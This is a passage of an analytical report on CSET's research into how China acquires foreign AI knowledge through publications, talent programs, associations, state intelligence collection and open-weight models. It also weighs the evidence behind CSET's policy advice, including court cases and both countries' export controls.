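# CSET's research on how China acquires foreign AI knowledge, and its policy advice

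## What CSET means by technology transfer beyond espionage

Technology transfer is the movement of technical knowledge, skill or products from one country to another, whether lawful or not. Analysts at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research organisation at Georgetown University in Washington, have argued since 2019 that China learns from foreign AI work mostly by legal means, through publications, people, investment and joint research. American debate about transfer to China has long centred instead on theft, such as hacked networks, copied designs and engineers who leave with files. If the analysts are right, a government that wants to slow the transfer has to consider limiting lawful activities that American science also depends on, including the open publication of AI research.

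### The centre and the authors

CSET opened in January 2019 under Jason Matheny, a former director of IARPA, the US intelligence community's research-funding agency. Helen Toner, who had helped to found the centre, became interim executive director on 2 September 2025, succeeding Dewey Murdick (CSET, *Helen Toner Named Interim Executive Director*). She still held the interim title in April 2026, when she testified to the Senate Judiciary Committee on Chinese theft of American innovation (CSET, 2026).

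Foundations, companies and individuals fund CSET. Its *2025 Annual Report* (2026) lists Craig Falls and Google.org as donors of $1 million or more, Eric Schmidt and the Hewlett Foundation in the next band, and Apple and Nvidia as smaller donors. Some of these donors have a commercial stake in American policy on AI and on trade with China. CSET describes its work as independent of government, funder and ideology. Its policy advice appears under the names of the analysts who wrote it, and is best read as their own. The staff includes a translation manager and analysts who read Chinese, and much of the centre's China work starts from Chinese documents. In 2025, for example, its researchers reviewed nearly 3,000 AI-related contract awards for the Chinese military.

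William Hannas, the lead analyst on technology transfer, was in the CIA's leadership cadre before he came to Georgetown. Huey-Meei Chang, his regular co-author, is CSET's senior specialist on Chinese science and technology. Didi Kirsten Tatlow was a senior fellow at the German Council on Foreign Relations in Berlin when she and Hannas edited a book together.

### Legal, illegal, extralegal

Hannas and Chang's later work builds on their diagnosis in *China's Access to Foreign AI Technology* (2019), which sorts technology transfer routes from the United States to China into three classes.

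| Class | Examples from Hannas and Chang |
|---|---|
| Legal | Purchases of technology or of whole companies; venture capital funds with Chinese state backing; joint research agreements; conferences; enrolment at US universities; patent mining; US companies' subsidiaries in China |
| Illegal | Traditional espionage; intrusion into computer networks; insider operations; breach of contract or of non-disclosure agreements; copyright and wilful patent infringement; reverse engineering |
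| Extralegal | Document acquisition facilities; talent programs, which pay scientists abroad to move, visit or share knowledge; technology transfer centres; parks for returning scholars; Sino-American professional associations; front organisations for government offices |

Hannas and Chang use "extralegal" for organisations whose transfers outsiders do not normally scrutinise. The term does not mean the transfers are unlawful; in their view, outsiders cannot know whether a given transaction was lawful. One example is a nominally non-governmental personnel-exchange association that shares its offices and staff with the state agency for recruiting foreign experts. Other examples are professional associations of Chinese and Chinese-American scientists. Hannas and Chang count about two dozen major ones in the United States, some claiming more than 10,000 members, and report that their Chinese-language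 websites usually include a pledge to support China's development.

The scheme's classes overlap because the legal and illegal lists name activities, while the extralegal lists name organisations and types of person, including people who attend exchange forums abroad and Chinese postdoctoral researchers at US government laboratories. A lawful conference visit, for example, also becomes part of an extralegal transfer if the visitor belongs to one of the listed organisations. The illegal list is also loose, since it includes breach of contract, which is ordinarily a matter for a civil court, and reverse engineering, which American trade-secret law expressly permits.

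### Old channels, new technology

Hannas and Chang argue that China's pursuit of foreign AI continues an older pattern. By their account, Chinese collectors first sought components for weapons and products, then the technology for making the components, and finally the basic science. Because algorithms are abstract, seeing new work early matters more in AI than in most fields. Hannas and Chang looked for AI in the channels that China had built for older technologies and found it in most of them.

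In its July 2017 AI plan, the State Council, China's cabinet, called for cooperation with leading foreign institutes, acquisitions abroad and foreign research centres in China. Returnee parks house companies founded on knowledge from abroad. Notices inviting start-ups to these parks began to mention AI in 2017; one ranked it eighth among the fields wanted in 2018, and another ranked it second for 2019. An association of Chinese scholars in McLean, Virginia, passed two AI projects to the city of Tangshan in 2010 and proposed eight in 2019. Microsoft had run a research laboratory in Beijing since 1998, and Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent had outposts on the American west coast. Hannas and Chang also cite a count by the market analysts CB Insights of 641 investments in American AI technology by China-based investors between 2012 and mid-2017, worth $19 billion.

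This is good evidence that AI knowledge is transferred through these channels, but weak evidence of how much. Interest in AI rose everywhere in those years, which could by itself explain the increase from two projects to eight.

The authors worked from Chinese material on the open web: ministry plans, recruitment notices, and the websites of laboratories and associations. They call their examples representative and don't claim to be exhaustive. Much of the evidence is what Chinese organisations publish about themselves, so it is hard to dismiss as American suspicion. The authors set espionage aside as beyond an unclassified study. Their central judgment is that the main practices behind AI transfer are not illegal, but their survey had little chance of finding illegal ones. The judgment may well be correct, and Hannas had a career in intelligence to draw on, but it is an expert's opinion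 and not a measurement of how much transfer is legal.

They also know of no metric for whether the United States or China gains more from American laboratories in China, or for Chinese state investment in American incubators. The evidence on joint academic work was ambiguous. China had led the world in AI papers since 2006 by a Tsinghua University count, which suggests that a good deal of knowledge flows outward, but 53 percent of those papers had international co-authors. The researchers could not find a credible number for Chinese nationals doing AI-related graduate or postdoctoral work in the United States, and their very rough estimate was 2,600 to 3,500. These gaps complicate decisions about publication, because the case for any restriction depends on who gains more from openness.

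Hannas and Chang also leave open how far Beijing coordinates the network. State Council directives reappear in ministry policies, recruitment calls and the minutes of associations abroad. But Hannas and Chang describe much of the network as disorganised and duplicative, mostly the result of ad hoc initiatives, and note that the associations vary in how closely they identify with China. In their summary, however, they describe the state, Chinese organisations and the diaspora as responding "in lockstep", which overstates their evidence.

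### The book

*China's Quest for Foreign Technology: Beyond Espionage* (Hannas and Tatlow, 2021) extended the survey to all technology and to other target countries. The book came out in September 2020 with a copyright date of 2021. It has eighteen chapters by sixteen authors, many with a background in intelligence or defence. Its six parts cover the transfer venues, the system in operation, the networks in Europe and East Asia, case studies, the military and security uses, and attempts to manage the problem. James Mulvenon and Anna Puglisi, who wrote *Chinese Industrial Espionage* with Hannas in 2013, contribute several chapters. Hannas and Chang wrote the AI chapter, which the publisher lists under the title of their 2019 report.

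In the book's conclusion, Hannas and Tatlow argue that borrowing, theft and domestic research work together as one mixed system that has been "remarkably effective". It lowers the cost of research and lets the Communist Party gain new ideas without the openness that democracies rely on for them. On this view, a policy aimed only at theft would miss most of what it needs to address.

Calling the programs "effective" goes further than the evidence. In 2019 Hannas and Chang offered three points as their best proof that China benefited: it had used the programs to reach parity in many disciplines, the programs kept multiplying, and spending on foreign technology had at times rivalled the budget for domestic research. The spending figures, which date from 1997 to 2005, show that Chinese officials believed in the programs, but not how much foreign knowledge contributed compared with Chinese universities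 and companies. The claim that foreign technology "fuels much of China's development" is therefore plausible but unquantified.

The book also makes a stronger claim about the state's role. In its twelfth chapter, *The Impact of China's Policies*, Tatlow, Walton and Puglisi deny that the practices are "rogue acts" and attribute them to a comprehensive strategy that the Chinese state designed and carries out. This is hard to reconcile with the disorganised and duplicative network described in 2019, although both descriptions could be true of different parts of the network.

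Reviewers mostly liked the book. Andrew Nathan, in *Foreign Affairs*, called it deeply researched and sophisticated, and the *Journal of Cyber Policy* recommended it as an excellent guide for policymakers. Vann, in *China's Insatiable Thirst For Tech*, a review for the security magazine *per Concordiam*, called it a superb anthology. The sharpest criticism came from D. Mitch of the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, in the library journal *CHOICE*. Mitch found that each chapter reads like an intelligence brief, full of acronyms and often light on extended exposition and analysis, and that every contributor mainly aims to draw attention to the threat. Mitch still recommended the book. The criticism also applies to the 2019 report, which lists many channels but only briefly discusses what passes through them. Routledge, which published the book, chose most of these excerpts for its sales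 page, which is a reason to give the praise less weight.

### The argument about creativity

Hannas and Chang reject the belief, which comforts many Americans, that China will stay behind because it copies. They call this belief in a "creative advantage" a shibboleth and think it dangerous because it excuses inaction, though they concede that it has some historical and empirical support. They argue that China already does important work in fields it cares about, such as hypersonics, genomics and cryptography, and that investment on China's scale will produce successes by sheer quantity. They add that China can pick up foreign ideas before others see their value, and that the ability to apply an idea may matter more than having had it first. They also say that so many scientists of Chinese origin work abroad, and science has become so international, that talk of what "China" can and cannot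 do is mostly meaningless.

The authors add a theory of Chinese culture that their argument doesn't need. They distinguish creativity that rearranges the elements of a given context, at which they say China "clearly excels", from creativity that joins patterns from distant fields, which they associate with Western breakthroughs. They write that Asian and Western scholars agree that cultural traditions bias China against radical innovation, and they cite eight works as support, the newest from 2003. For the two kinds of creativity they rely chiefly on Hannas's own 2003 book, whose subtitle is *How Asian Orthography Curbs Creativity*. None of these works tests the output of Chinese AI researchers, and the claim about culture is hard to reconcile with the authors' own remark that it is mostly meaningless to discuss what "China" can do.

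Hannas and Chang return to the theory in *Chinese Technology Transfer*, the book's opening chapter. They write that China has struggled with a "creativity problem" for much of its history, and they trace its transfer practices to habits more than a century old, or older "if one considers cognitive preferences". Their historical evidence is stronger than their psychological argument. After a series of lost wars, nineteenth-century reformers proposed keeping Chinese learning as the substance and adopting Western learning for its uses. Critics have long objected that a technology does not thrive apart from the society that produced it. Hannas and Chang answer that the formula has guided Chinese industrial development since 1949, with some success.

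Hannas and Chang's forecast that China will keep drawing on foreign work could hold for political reasons alone, since access is easy and liberalisation would be risky for the regime. But publication policy depends on why China relies on foreign ideas. If the reason is cultural, China will need them indefinitely, and cutting them off would do lasting harm to its research. If the reliance belongs to a stage of development, foreign ideas will matter less to China as its own research improves, and restrictions would achieve less each year. Hannas and Chang's later work leans towards the second explanation. In a 2025 article for *The Diplomat*, which CSET quotes, they complained that Western observers think large statistical models are China's only path to artificial general intelligence, when Chinese researchers are seriously pursuing several. That range of approaches would be surprising if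 Chinese culture had a distaste for abstraction.

### Where the classes blur

An engineer in Beijing who downloads a paper that an American laboratory has posted publicly clearly breaks no American law. If the same paper arrives through the Institute of Scientific and Technical Information of China, a state body that collects foreign technical literature, the route counts as extralegal, because Hannas and Chang list the institute among their document acquisition facilities. The act is the same and still legal. Only the scale and organisation differ, which are reasons for interest but not for suspecting a crime.

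The case of a professor who holds posts in both countries without disclosing them is harder to classify as legal, illegal or extralegal. The second post may be lawful, but hiding it from a funder may not be, and neither fact establishes whether any knowledge was improperly transferred. American prosecutors tried to treat the concealment as the offence. They argued that Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, schemed to defraud NASA, which had funded him, by not disclosing his work in China. According to AIP's FYI, a science policy news service, the Justice Department saw such cases as part of a systematic Chinese effort to exploit American research, even where nobody had stolen anything, while critics saw minor administrative lapses. A federal judge acquitted Hu in September 2021, after a jury had failed to agree on a verdict. Times Higher Education's *China spying case ends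 as US judge acquits Anming Hu* (2021) reports that the judge concluded Hu had run into confusing rules and had made no definitive attempt to deceive.

One of Hannas and Chang's examples is an AI-based camera. Researchers worked on it at the University of Alabama, and a company based in Wuhan and Silicon Valley markets it. The case comes from the website of a Chinese talent exchange association, which listed about 6,570 transfers of foreign know-how. Hannas and Chang give no further details. If the university licensed the invention, this is ordinary commercial use of academic research, which American universities encourage. If someone took the design without permission, it is theft or breach of contract. The listing shows that an official body wanted credit for the transfer, but not whether the transfer was legal. That is "unknowable" only because nobody has checked, since the university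 could say whether it granted a licence.

The case of Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer, is an example of illegal technology transfer. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted him on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. According to *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California, Ding copied more than two thousand pages on the chips, networks and software of Google's AI supercomputers to a personal account between May 2022 and April 2023. Meanwhile he discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and founded another. In late 2023 he applied to a talent program in Shanghai, promising to help China reach the international level in computing infrastructure.

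That application links an illegal act to an extralegal channel, and the espionage charges depended on that link. Judge Vince Chhabria had held in an earlier ruling, reported by Courthouse News, that the statute does not require a foreign government to have sponsored the theft, only that the thief intends or knows that it will benefit one. On 20 August 2026 Chhabria found that prosecutors had not proved even this, and acquitted Ding of espionage but left the theft convictions in place. In the order, quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), he wrote that the evidence "merely suggested" that Ding had come to want "to make money off the Chinese government". Ding was sentenced to a year in prison less one day, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution, Miller (2026) reported in *Former Google engineer sentenced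 to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*.

Ding is appealing, according to MLex. In October the US government imposed sanctions, which do not depend on a jury, on five Chinese entities with ties to him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*).

The outcome fits Hannas and Chang's account better than the prosecutors'. Hannas and Chang describe a system that works largely by incentive, in which a state advertises what it wants and ambitious people respond, often without a traceable order. A court looking for intent to benefit a government will often find only that the person hoped the government would pay them. The case is less relevant to the question of publication, because everything Ding was convicted of stealing was already confidential, and no rule about research papers would have kept it at Google.

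## How China uses published research, code and models

The Chinese state employs a large staff to read published foreign research papers. Hannas and Chang describe this work in CSET's *China's STI Operations* (2021). STI stands for science and technology intelligence, the organised collection and analysis of foreign scientific and technical information. In China, it relies mostly on public sources.

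A published paper explains a method, and published code lets others run the method without programming it themselves. Releasing a model's weights, the numerical values set during training, gives others the trained model and saves them the cost of training it. Chinese developers have depended on foreign papers, code and weights to different degrees, and a limit on one does not necessarily affect the other two.

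### From foreign journals to Chinese users

Hannas and Chang trace the system to 1958 statutes and credit it with supporting China's development of nuclear and other strategic weapons. Beijing directs it, but separate, interlocking organisations at all levels do the work. Hannas and Chang put the staff at some 100,000 collectors, analysts and field operatives. In an undated CSET memo, *Establishing a new open-source National Science and Technology Analysis Center*, Chhabra, Hannas and colleagues give a figure of more than 60,000 collectors and analysts. Both figures are estimates, and the memo leaves out field operatives, which may explain part of the gap.

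China begins by collecting foreign technical information through bodies such as the Institute of Scientific and Technical Information of China and its military counterpart, the China Defense Science and Technology Information Center. China also posts science and technology diplomats to embassies and consulates in 52 countries. According to *China's Foreign Technology Wish List* (Fedasiuk, Weinstein and Puglisi, 2021), these diplomats watch for technical breakthroughs and look for investments that Chinese firms could make.

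Specialists in the relevant disciplines then analyse the material. The profession has more than a dozen journals of its own. Hannas and Chang found that its managers put great weight on measuring performance and on contact with "customers", the people who use the results.

A state centre in Shenzhen is one example of how material reaches those people. CSET's *International Science and Technology Information Center* (2024) translates the centre's description of itself. According to this description, the centre gives researchers throughout the city free full-text access to leading foreign journals from publishers including Elsevier, Springer Nature and Wiley. Its software searches papers, patents and news for research trends. It also builds profiles of scientists worldwide to help employers recruit, and it advises government bodies on future industries. The centre has a reason to make its services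 sound comprehensive, and its description does not include the number of people who use them.

Chinese has a single word, *qingbao*, for both information and intelligence. Hannas and Chang suggest this may help explain why Chinese officials turn to public sources first, while American agencies treat them as a supplement to secrets. This explanation is speculative. A simpler possibility is that agencies that pay for spies and satellites have good reason to rank the intelligence they get from them above journal articles.

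For AI, the system probably matters less than its size suggests. Private AI laboratories often announce their newest results in preprints, papers posted online before formal publication that anyone can read for free. A researcher in Beijing can open one as soon as a researcher in California can, without help from a state institute. The intelligence staff are more useful to ministries and to companies outside the field, which need someone to sort through the papers. Hannas calls this part of China's effort "arguably the most benign" in a Bloomberg interview that CSET excerpts in *The US Could Learn Something From China's Spy Tactics*.

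### The proposed American centre

Hannas and Chang recommend that the United States read foreign science as China does. In 2019 they proposed a task force under the Director of National Intelligence, with cleared staff and access to secret intelligence. By 2021 they wanted a National Science and Technology Analysis Center.

Chhabra and colleagues would make the centre an independent body like the National Science Foundation. They would keep it out of the intelligence community because the law governing intelligence agencies makes it harder for them to share information with outsiders and to compare foreign capabilities with American ones. The centre would help the government decide which research to fund and which foreign partners to work with, and would also look for unwanted transfers. They note in their memo that the United States carried out more than two-thirds of the world's research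 and development in 1960 and now carries out less than a third, so most new work appears elsewhere. They cite as a precedent the Foreign Broadcast Information Service, a defunct American open-source agency that many people consider a major Cold War asset.

Hannas took the proposal to a House subcommittee on 19 October 2023, in the hearing *IP and Strategic Competition with China* (US House of Representatives, 2023). The written testimony, *Managing the dual challenges of Chinese technology appropriation* (Hannas, 2023), calls American monitoring of foreign science "pathetic" and puts China ahead by two or more orders of magnitude in size, quality and professionalism, among other things. That may be roughly right for size, but nobody can measure quality that way. A count of state employees also omits the reading that American companies and universities do for themselves. A better argument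 for the centre is that Chinese scientists commonly read English but few of their American colleagues read Chinese, which in practice closes a good deal of public Chinese work to Americans.

The centre would copy China's collection methods but leave China's sources open, so American researchers would go on publishing as before. None of the eighteen remedies that Hannas and Chang attached to the testimony is a limit on publication. The remedies include online databases of foreign funding at public universities, disclosure rules for researchers with federal grants, and a senior technology post in the White House. The closest to a limit is a call for consistent laws on transferring American research to "at risk" countries, which Hannas and Chang would balance against the benefits of scientific exchange.

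Hannas argues that the government can't stop unwanted transfers until it knows what China needs. This argument is sound for company sales and secrets, but the government can't stop the transfer of a paper that is already public. The centre could therefore affect what China learns from papers only by warning researchers before they publish. Hannas also told the subcommittee that he had "nothing useful to say" about how to counter Chinese AI. He argues for better information but leaves open whether to withhold any.

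The Washington Times (2023), citing a source close to a House committee, reported that Google DeepMind staff told House members in a private meeting in May 2023 that they feared China would use their research for military purposes. An American reading service would do little to address that fear.

### Foreign code and imported parts

In 2019 Helen Toner pointed out that Chinese developers relied on TensorFlow and PyTorch, two American machine-learning frameworks. A framework is a library of ready-made code for building and training models. Google released TensorFlow and Facebook released PyTorch as open-source software, which anyone may download, use and change.

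Relying on such code differs from relying on an imported machine, because a developer who has a copy can keep using it whatever the supplier's government decides. If access were cut off, Chinese users would lose new versions and a say in how the framework develops, which matters in a field that changes quickly, but their existing programs would still run. A cut-off would also give Chinese companies a reason to finish their own frameworks.

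Chinese officials and journalists have worried more about imported goods. *Chokepoints* (2022), by CSET's translation manager Ben Murphy, examines the import dependencies that Chinese sources named. Its main source was a 2018 series in *Science and Technology Daily*, a state newspaper, on 35 technologies that China had trouble making for itself. Most were equipment, components or materials, such as the lithography machines that print circuits onto chips. A few were software, including operating systems and database management systems.

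The series is good evidence of where Chinese writers thought foreign governments could hurt China, because the writers had no reason to exaggerate China's weakness to Americans. They may, however, have exaggerated it to Chinese readers to win funding. The absence of research papers from the list does not mean that papers were unimportant, since a list of things foreigners might withhold would naturally omit what they share freely.

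### What joint papers can show

Hannas and Chang cite a 2018 Tsinghua University report that found 53 percent of China's AI papers had international co-authors. Contact with researchers abroad was therefore common, but the figure isn't enough to show a deep dependence on foreign science, because it doesn't indicate who supplied the ideas, whether the foreign author was a Chinese scientist working abroad, or whether the paper would have appeared without the partnership.

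The figure is also hard to reconcile with other research from the time. The publisher Elsevier and partners including the Chinese Academy of Sciences found that Chinese AI researchers were "relatively isolated" and had low rates of international cooperation, according to Caixin Global's *China is Top Producer of AI Papers, But Researchers Are 'Isolated'* (2019). The most likely explanation is that the Tsinghua and Elsevier analysts counted different sets of papers, and neither result should be given much weight on its own.

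CSET's *Comparing U.S. and Chinese Contributions to High-Impact AI Research* (2022) examined the most-cited 5 percent of the world's AI publications. Collaborations between the United States and China made up 24 percent of each country's highly cited papers in 2019. The share is the same for both because the joint papers count toward both countries' totals, which were by then about equal. A rule that ended joint work would therefore have put at risk about a quarter of America's most-cited AI papers as well as China's.

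Researchers in the United States and China wrote more than 46,000 AI papers together in a decade, more than any other pair of nations, according to Georgetown data in The National's *How US and China collaborate on AI despite rivalry* (2025). China now seems to need this collaboration less than its partners do. A report covered in Times Higher Education's *China produces more AI research than US, UK and EU combined* describes China as the strongest collaborator of all three, but says it needs "less reciprocal collaboration than any of them". The Nature Index, which tracks research output, also shows that China is less connected internationally than the United States, Britain or Germany, according to South China Morning Post's *China churning out AI research*. Zhang (2026), of the Australia-China Relations Institute, finds that China leads in volume while the United States keeps structural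 influence in the research network.

### Who reads whom

The quality of Chinese research rose along with its quantity. According to the same CSET comparison, China produced half as many highly cited AI papers as the United States in 2010 and matched it in 2019. Over those years, China's share of papers at thirteen leading AI conferences rose from 13 to 31 percent, while the American share fell from 55 to 51 percent. The conference figures are the better guide to how Chinese research is regarded abroad, because citation counts favour a country with many researchers who cite one another. Only 35 percent of citations to China's highly cited papers came from outside China.

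Highly cited Chinese papers clustered in computer vision and in uses of AI for surveillance and industry, while highly cited American papers clustered in AI ethics and safety and in new deep-learning methods, such as the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. This suggests that up to 2019 Chinese researchers drew many of their basic methods from foreign papers and did much of their own best work in applying them. The evidence is indirect, because the topics of papers don't show which group borrowed an idea from the other.

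China now has a large lead in the number of AI papers. *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (2025) divides the credit for each joint paper among the countries involved. By that count, China's share of the world total rose from under 5 percent in 2000 to nearly 36 percent in 2025, while the combined share of the United States and the European Union fell from over 57 percent to under 25 percent. An American limit on papers would now leave most of the literature untouched. It could still remove a larger share of the important ideas than of the papers, because American work has been concentrated in basic methods, but paper counts can't measure that share.

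### Imitation or independent direction

CSET's studies of Chinese work towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), software that can match or exceed people in most or all fields, suggest that China is not only a follower. In the 2023 testimony Hannas summarises the studies up to that year and describes three approaches that Chinese scientists recognise. The first is the large language model, trained with huge amounts of data and computing power. The second is brain-inspired AI, in which researchers describe the brain's physical processes mathematically and run the descriptions as algorithms. The third links human brains directly to computers to enhance human thought.

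Hannas's team found about thirty Chinese laboratories and centres for brain-inspired AI. Supporters like the approach because a brain learns from few examples and uses about 25 watts. Their slogan is "big tasks with small data". Pu Muming's enterprises in Shanghai include large macaque colonies for experiments on living brains. Zhu Songchun runs the Beijing Institute of General Artificial Intelligence, which opened in 2020 with a planned staff of 1,000. He considers the pursuit of AGI as important as China's development of nuclear weapons, missiles and satellites.

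Hannas and colleagues later collected Chinese criticisms of large language models in another CSET study. Together, these studies are persuasive evidence that influential Chinese scientists choose their own goals and disagree with the American emphasis on ever larger language models, but weaker evidence that the alternatives work. CSET's analysts had more evidence about the size of institutes and the ambitions of their directors, which show what the state will pay for, than about results. The Chinese systems that have since spread around the world are mostly large language models, built by companies using the approach the critics doubted.

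Research that China directs independently can still draw on foreign knowledge. Pu returned to China from abroad, and Zhu was a professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, with funding from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. They brought American training to projects that few American funders had backed on the same scale. Limits on papers would not have prevented this, since the two men carried their knowledge with them.

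Hannas calls China's access to foreign know-how "a decisive factor" in its AI development. In *Dr. William Hannas testimony before Senate Small Business Committee*, he adds that the transfer system "is not abating" as China's own achievements grow. Continued use of foreign papers is to be expected, because scientists in every advanced country keep reading foreign work, and a country at parity has more researchers able to use it. The same persistence in talent programs or theft would be a striking finding.

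### Weights that flow out of China

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone with enough computing power can download and run. Much of the flow of these models has reversed and now runs from China to other countries. *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford study by Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025), describes widespread global adoption of Chinese open-weight models. The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025* reports that by the end of that year these models were slightly ahead of American open-weight models and had almost caught up with the leading closed models, whose owners keep the weights private.

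American controls on chip exports, which began in October 2022, contributed to this by pushing Chinese developers towards efficient designs. One in particular was the "mixture of experts", which uses only part of the network for each piece of text. Such models are also cheap for others to run. Chinese state support also helped, though Meinhardt and colleagues do not consider it the only cause and see no guarantee that the support will last.

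*The Use of Open Models in Research*, a CSET study by Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025), examines more than 250 publications in which researchers used open language models in ways that required the weights. It groups these uses into seven kinds, including fine-tuning, in which researchers train a finished model further for a task of their own, and examining what happens inside a model. In the sampled papers on closed models, researchers did almost nothing but prompting, which means sending a model inputs and studying its outputs.

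Miller and colleagues argue convincingly that a paper describing a model is no substitute for its weights. Their study can't show how much AI research depends on weights, because they chose publications that needed them. It also doesn't show that the weights must be American. If American companies stopped releasing theirs, many researchers could do the same work with Chinese models, and American influence over the tools of research would shrink. Two other CSET authors, Daniels and Dohmen, urged more American support for open models in March 2026.

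Seven months later, on 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed to ban exports of 14 technologies and restrict exports of 26 more, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026). Of the 40 technologies, 23 concern AI. The draft targets top-ranked foundation models, the large general models on which developers build other products, and advanced agents, according to DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026). It also covers chip design and large computing clusters.

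The draft covers models that contain restricted technology when they are deployed abroad, but exempts access through an application programming interface, where a customer's software sends requests to a model on the company's own servers (AsiaOne, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, 2026). An open-weight release of such a model is covered, because anyone who downloads the weights has a copy they can run anywhere.

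EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) reports that China has required advance registration for some transfers since 16 October, although the longer list is still a draft. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that within a week, a social media account affiliated with state television announced that the AI companies DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them overseas.

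In effect this is a mild control on publishing model weights. Limiting papers would be a separate step. The two registrations were quick, which suggests that Beijing wants a say over releases more than it wants to end them, though two approvals are a small sample. The ministries present the revision as routine and directed at no country. PBS News' *China says it will curb tech exports, including AI* (2026) notes that it came as China and the United States were making progress in talks on AI safety. Whatever the motive, Beijing now considers some Chinese AI worth withholding, which would make little sense if Chinese companies only copied foreign work. The new rules can't recall models that users abroad have already downloaded, and American controls on weights would have the same limitation.

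## Talent as a route for transfer and as an American advantage

Someone who downloads a model's weights gets the whole model but not the experience of the team that trained it. Engineers learn by trial and error which data to discard, which early signs mean a training run will fail, and which of the many settings in a paper matter. They seldom write this down, because journals have little room for failures and skilled people often can't explain what they do. Scholars call this tacit knowledge. It spreads when someone who has it changes jobs or works beside someone who lacks it.

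*A Quarter of US-Trained Scientists Eventually Leave* (Shvadron, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives a rough measure of how much a scientist's presence in a country matters. The study links people who earned science and engineering doctorates at American universities between 1980 and 2019 to their later papers, and to the patents worldwide that cite those papers. For graduates who left the country, American patent owners made about 70 percent of the citations to work published before the move and about 50 percent of those to later work. The destination country's share rose from roughly 2 to 10 percent.

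Companies everywhere could read the papers from both periods, so access is unlikely to explain the change. New topics or new collaborators might explain part of it. Patents are also an imperfect measure of how AI research is used, because companies use many AI ideas without patenting them. Still, the figures suggest that where research is used depends partly on where the scientist works.

### From the call for applicants to the "two bases"

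Recruitment starts with a government plan. The State Council's 2017 AI plan calls for recruiting top foreign AI experts through "special channels" and "flexible introduction", which covers project work and consulting. Consulates, recruitment websites and associations abroad then circulate calls for applicants. In April 2019, for example, a network of Chinese-American professors ran a notice for the city of Pinghu that included projects in AI and robotics.

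Some recruits move to China for a year or more. Recruits who start companies in state-run parks may get cheap offices and grants that sometimes exceed $140,000. Hannas and Chang also describe a "two bases" arrangement, in which a scientist keeps a job abroad and sends information to China.

According to Fedasiuk and Weinstein (2020), in *Overseas Professionals and Technology Transfer to China*, the Chinese government turned to such arrangements because it realised in the 2000s that it was losing the competition to bring its emigrant scientists home. It began encouraging them to "serve the nation" from abroad. A high stay rate (the share of foreign graduates still in the United States after a given number of years) is therefore good for American laboratories, but it does not prove that little knowledge reaches China.

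China's best-known talent program, the Thousand Talents Plan, dates from 2008. CSET's *Mapping China's Sprawling Efforts to Recruit Scientists* counts more than 250 such programs. CSET catalogues them in an online database, which *Chinese Talent Program Tracker* (Weinstein 2020) describes as a work in progress. The database is useful for checking what a program offers and whom it aims to recruit. But a long list of programs could mean either heavy recruitment or many small offices competing for the same people.

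Hannas and Chang looked for AI recruits by searching online for the Thousand Talents name together with AI disciplines, and stopped at 100 examples. These recruits came overwhelmingly from the United States and were typically professors. Some also held posts in China, and others had received money from both the Chinese and US governments, including the US Department of Defense. The sample is a fair picture of the kind of person the program wanted, but not of how many AI scientists joined, because Hannas and Chang set the cap themselves and a web search favours people with prominent web pages. They also did not trace what any of the 100 passed on. Better evidence has since become harder to get. The program stopped posting lists of the people it selected, and Weinstein has described how the programs became more secretive under American scrutiny (in a discussion listed in CSET's *Chinese Talent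 Programs*).

### Associations and diplomats

Fedasiuk and Weinstein examined how 208 associations of Chinese professionals outside China described themselves online. Of these, 126, or 61 percent, advertised transferring technology to China. Among the 208 associations, 102 offered to exchange technical information, 67 to bring scientists to China and 27 to help with particular talent programs, and some offered more than one of these. Fewer than a third of the 126 were in the United States. Fedasiuk and Weinstein estimate that the 126 have 145,000 members, of whom they could confirm 123,440 from the websites of 55 groups.

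The 61 percent figure is probably too high for such associations in general. Most of the sample came from the member lists of two federations and a Chinese government outreach plan, all of which exist partly to connect emigrants with China. The keywords were also broad. "Exchange and cooperation" counted as exchanging technical information, and "overseas Chinese" counted as bringing scientists to China, so a social club could qualify on keywords alone if it described its members as overseas Chinese.

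The differences between the associations' Chinese and English websites are more telling. Of 53 associations with websites in both languages, 20 left substantial passages out of the English version, and 19 of those 20 advertised technology transfer only in Chinese. Careless translation may explain some of the omissions but is unlikely to explain such a consistent pattern. The authors could not tell, however, which groups act for the Chinese state and which share knowledge because scientists like to share it. They add that members may not know what their association advertises.

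The associations also help China's more than 140 science diplomats. Fedasiuk and colleagues analysed 642 "cooperation opportunities" that these diplomats reported between 2015 and 2020. AI-related terms appeared in 171 of them. Russia was the largest source of projects, and fewer than 12 percent were American. The consulate in Houston, which closed in July 2020, had referred most of the American ones.

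The authors checked a random sample of 30 companies to see whether the reports led to anything. They judged that 14 had gone on to work with Chinese firms or had otherwise exposed their intellectual property and that eight had not. They had too little information to judge the other eight. The count of 14 is generous, because it includes a Norwegian company that a Chinese firm had bought five days before the embassy filed its report, an Austrian company that had shown an aircraft design at a Shanghai air show in 2012, more than three years before the report, and a British sensor company whose developer took a job in e-commerce in Shenzhen. The authors acknowledge that the diplomats may have had no part in deals that came before their reports. The study is good evidence of what Chinese officials wanted but much weaker evidence of what they obtained.

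### Who comes and who stays

Other CSET researchers used American workforce data and were less worried. Counts of Chinese graduates across science and engineering are more reliable than Hannas and Chang's rough estimate for AI. Corrigan, Dunham and Zwetsloot (2022) report in *The Long-Term Stay Rates of International STEM PhD Graduates* that more than 55,000 Chinese nationals earned American doctorates in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) between 2000 and 2015. ITIF's *China Welcomes STEM Talent While the United States Pushes It Away* (2025) reports that Chinese graduates made up 37 percent of STEM doctorate holders on temporary visas in 2023.

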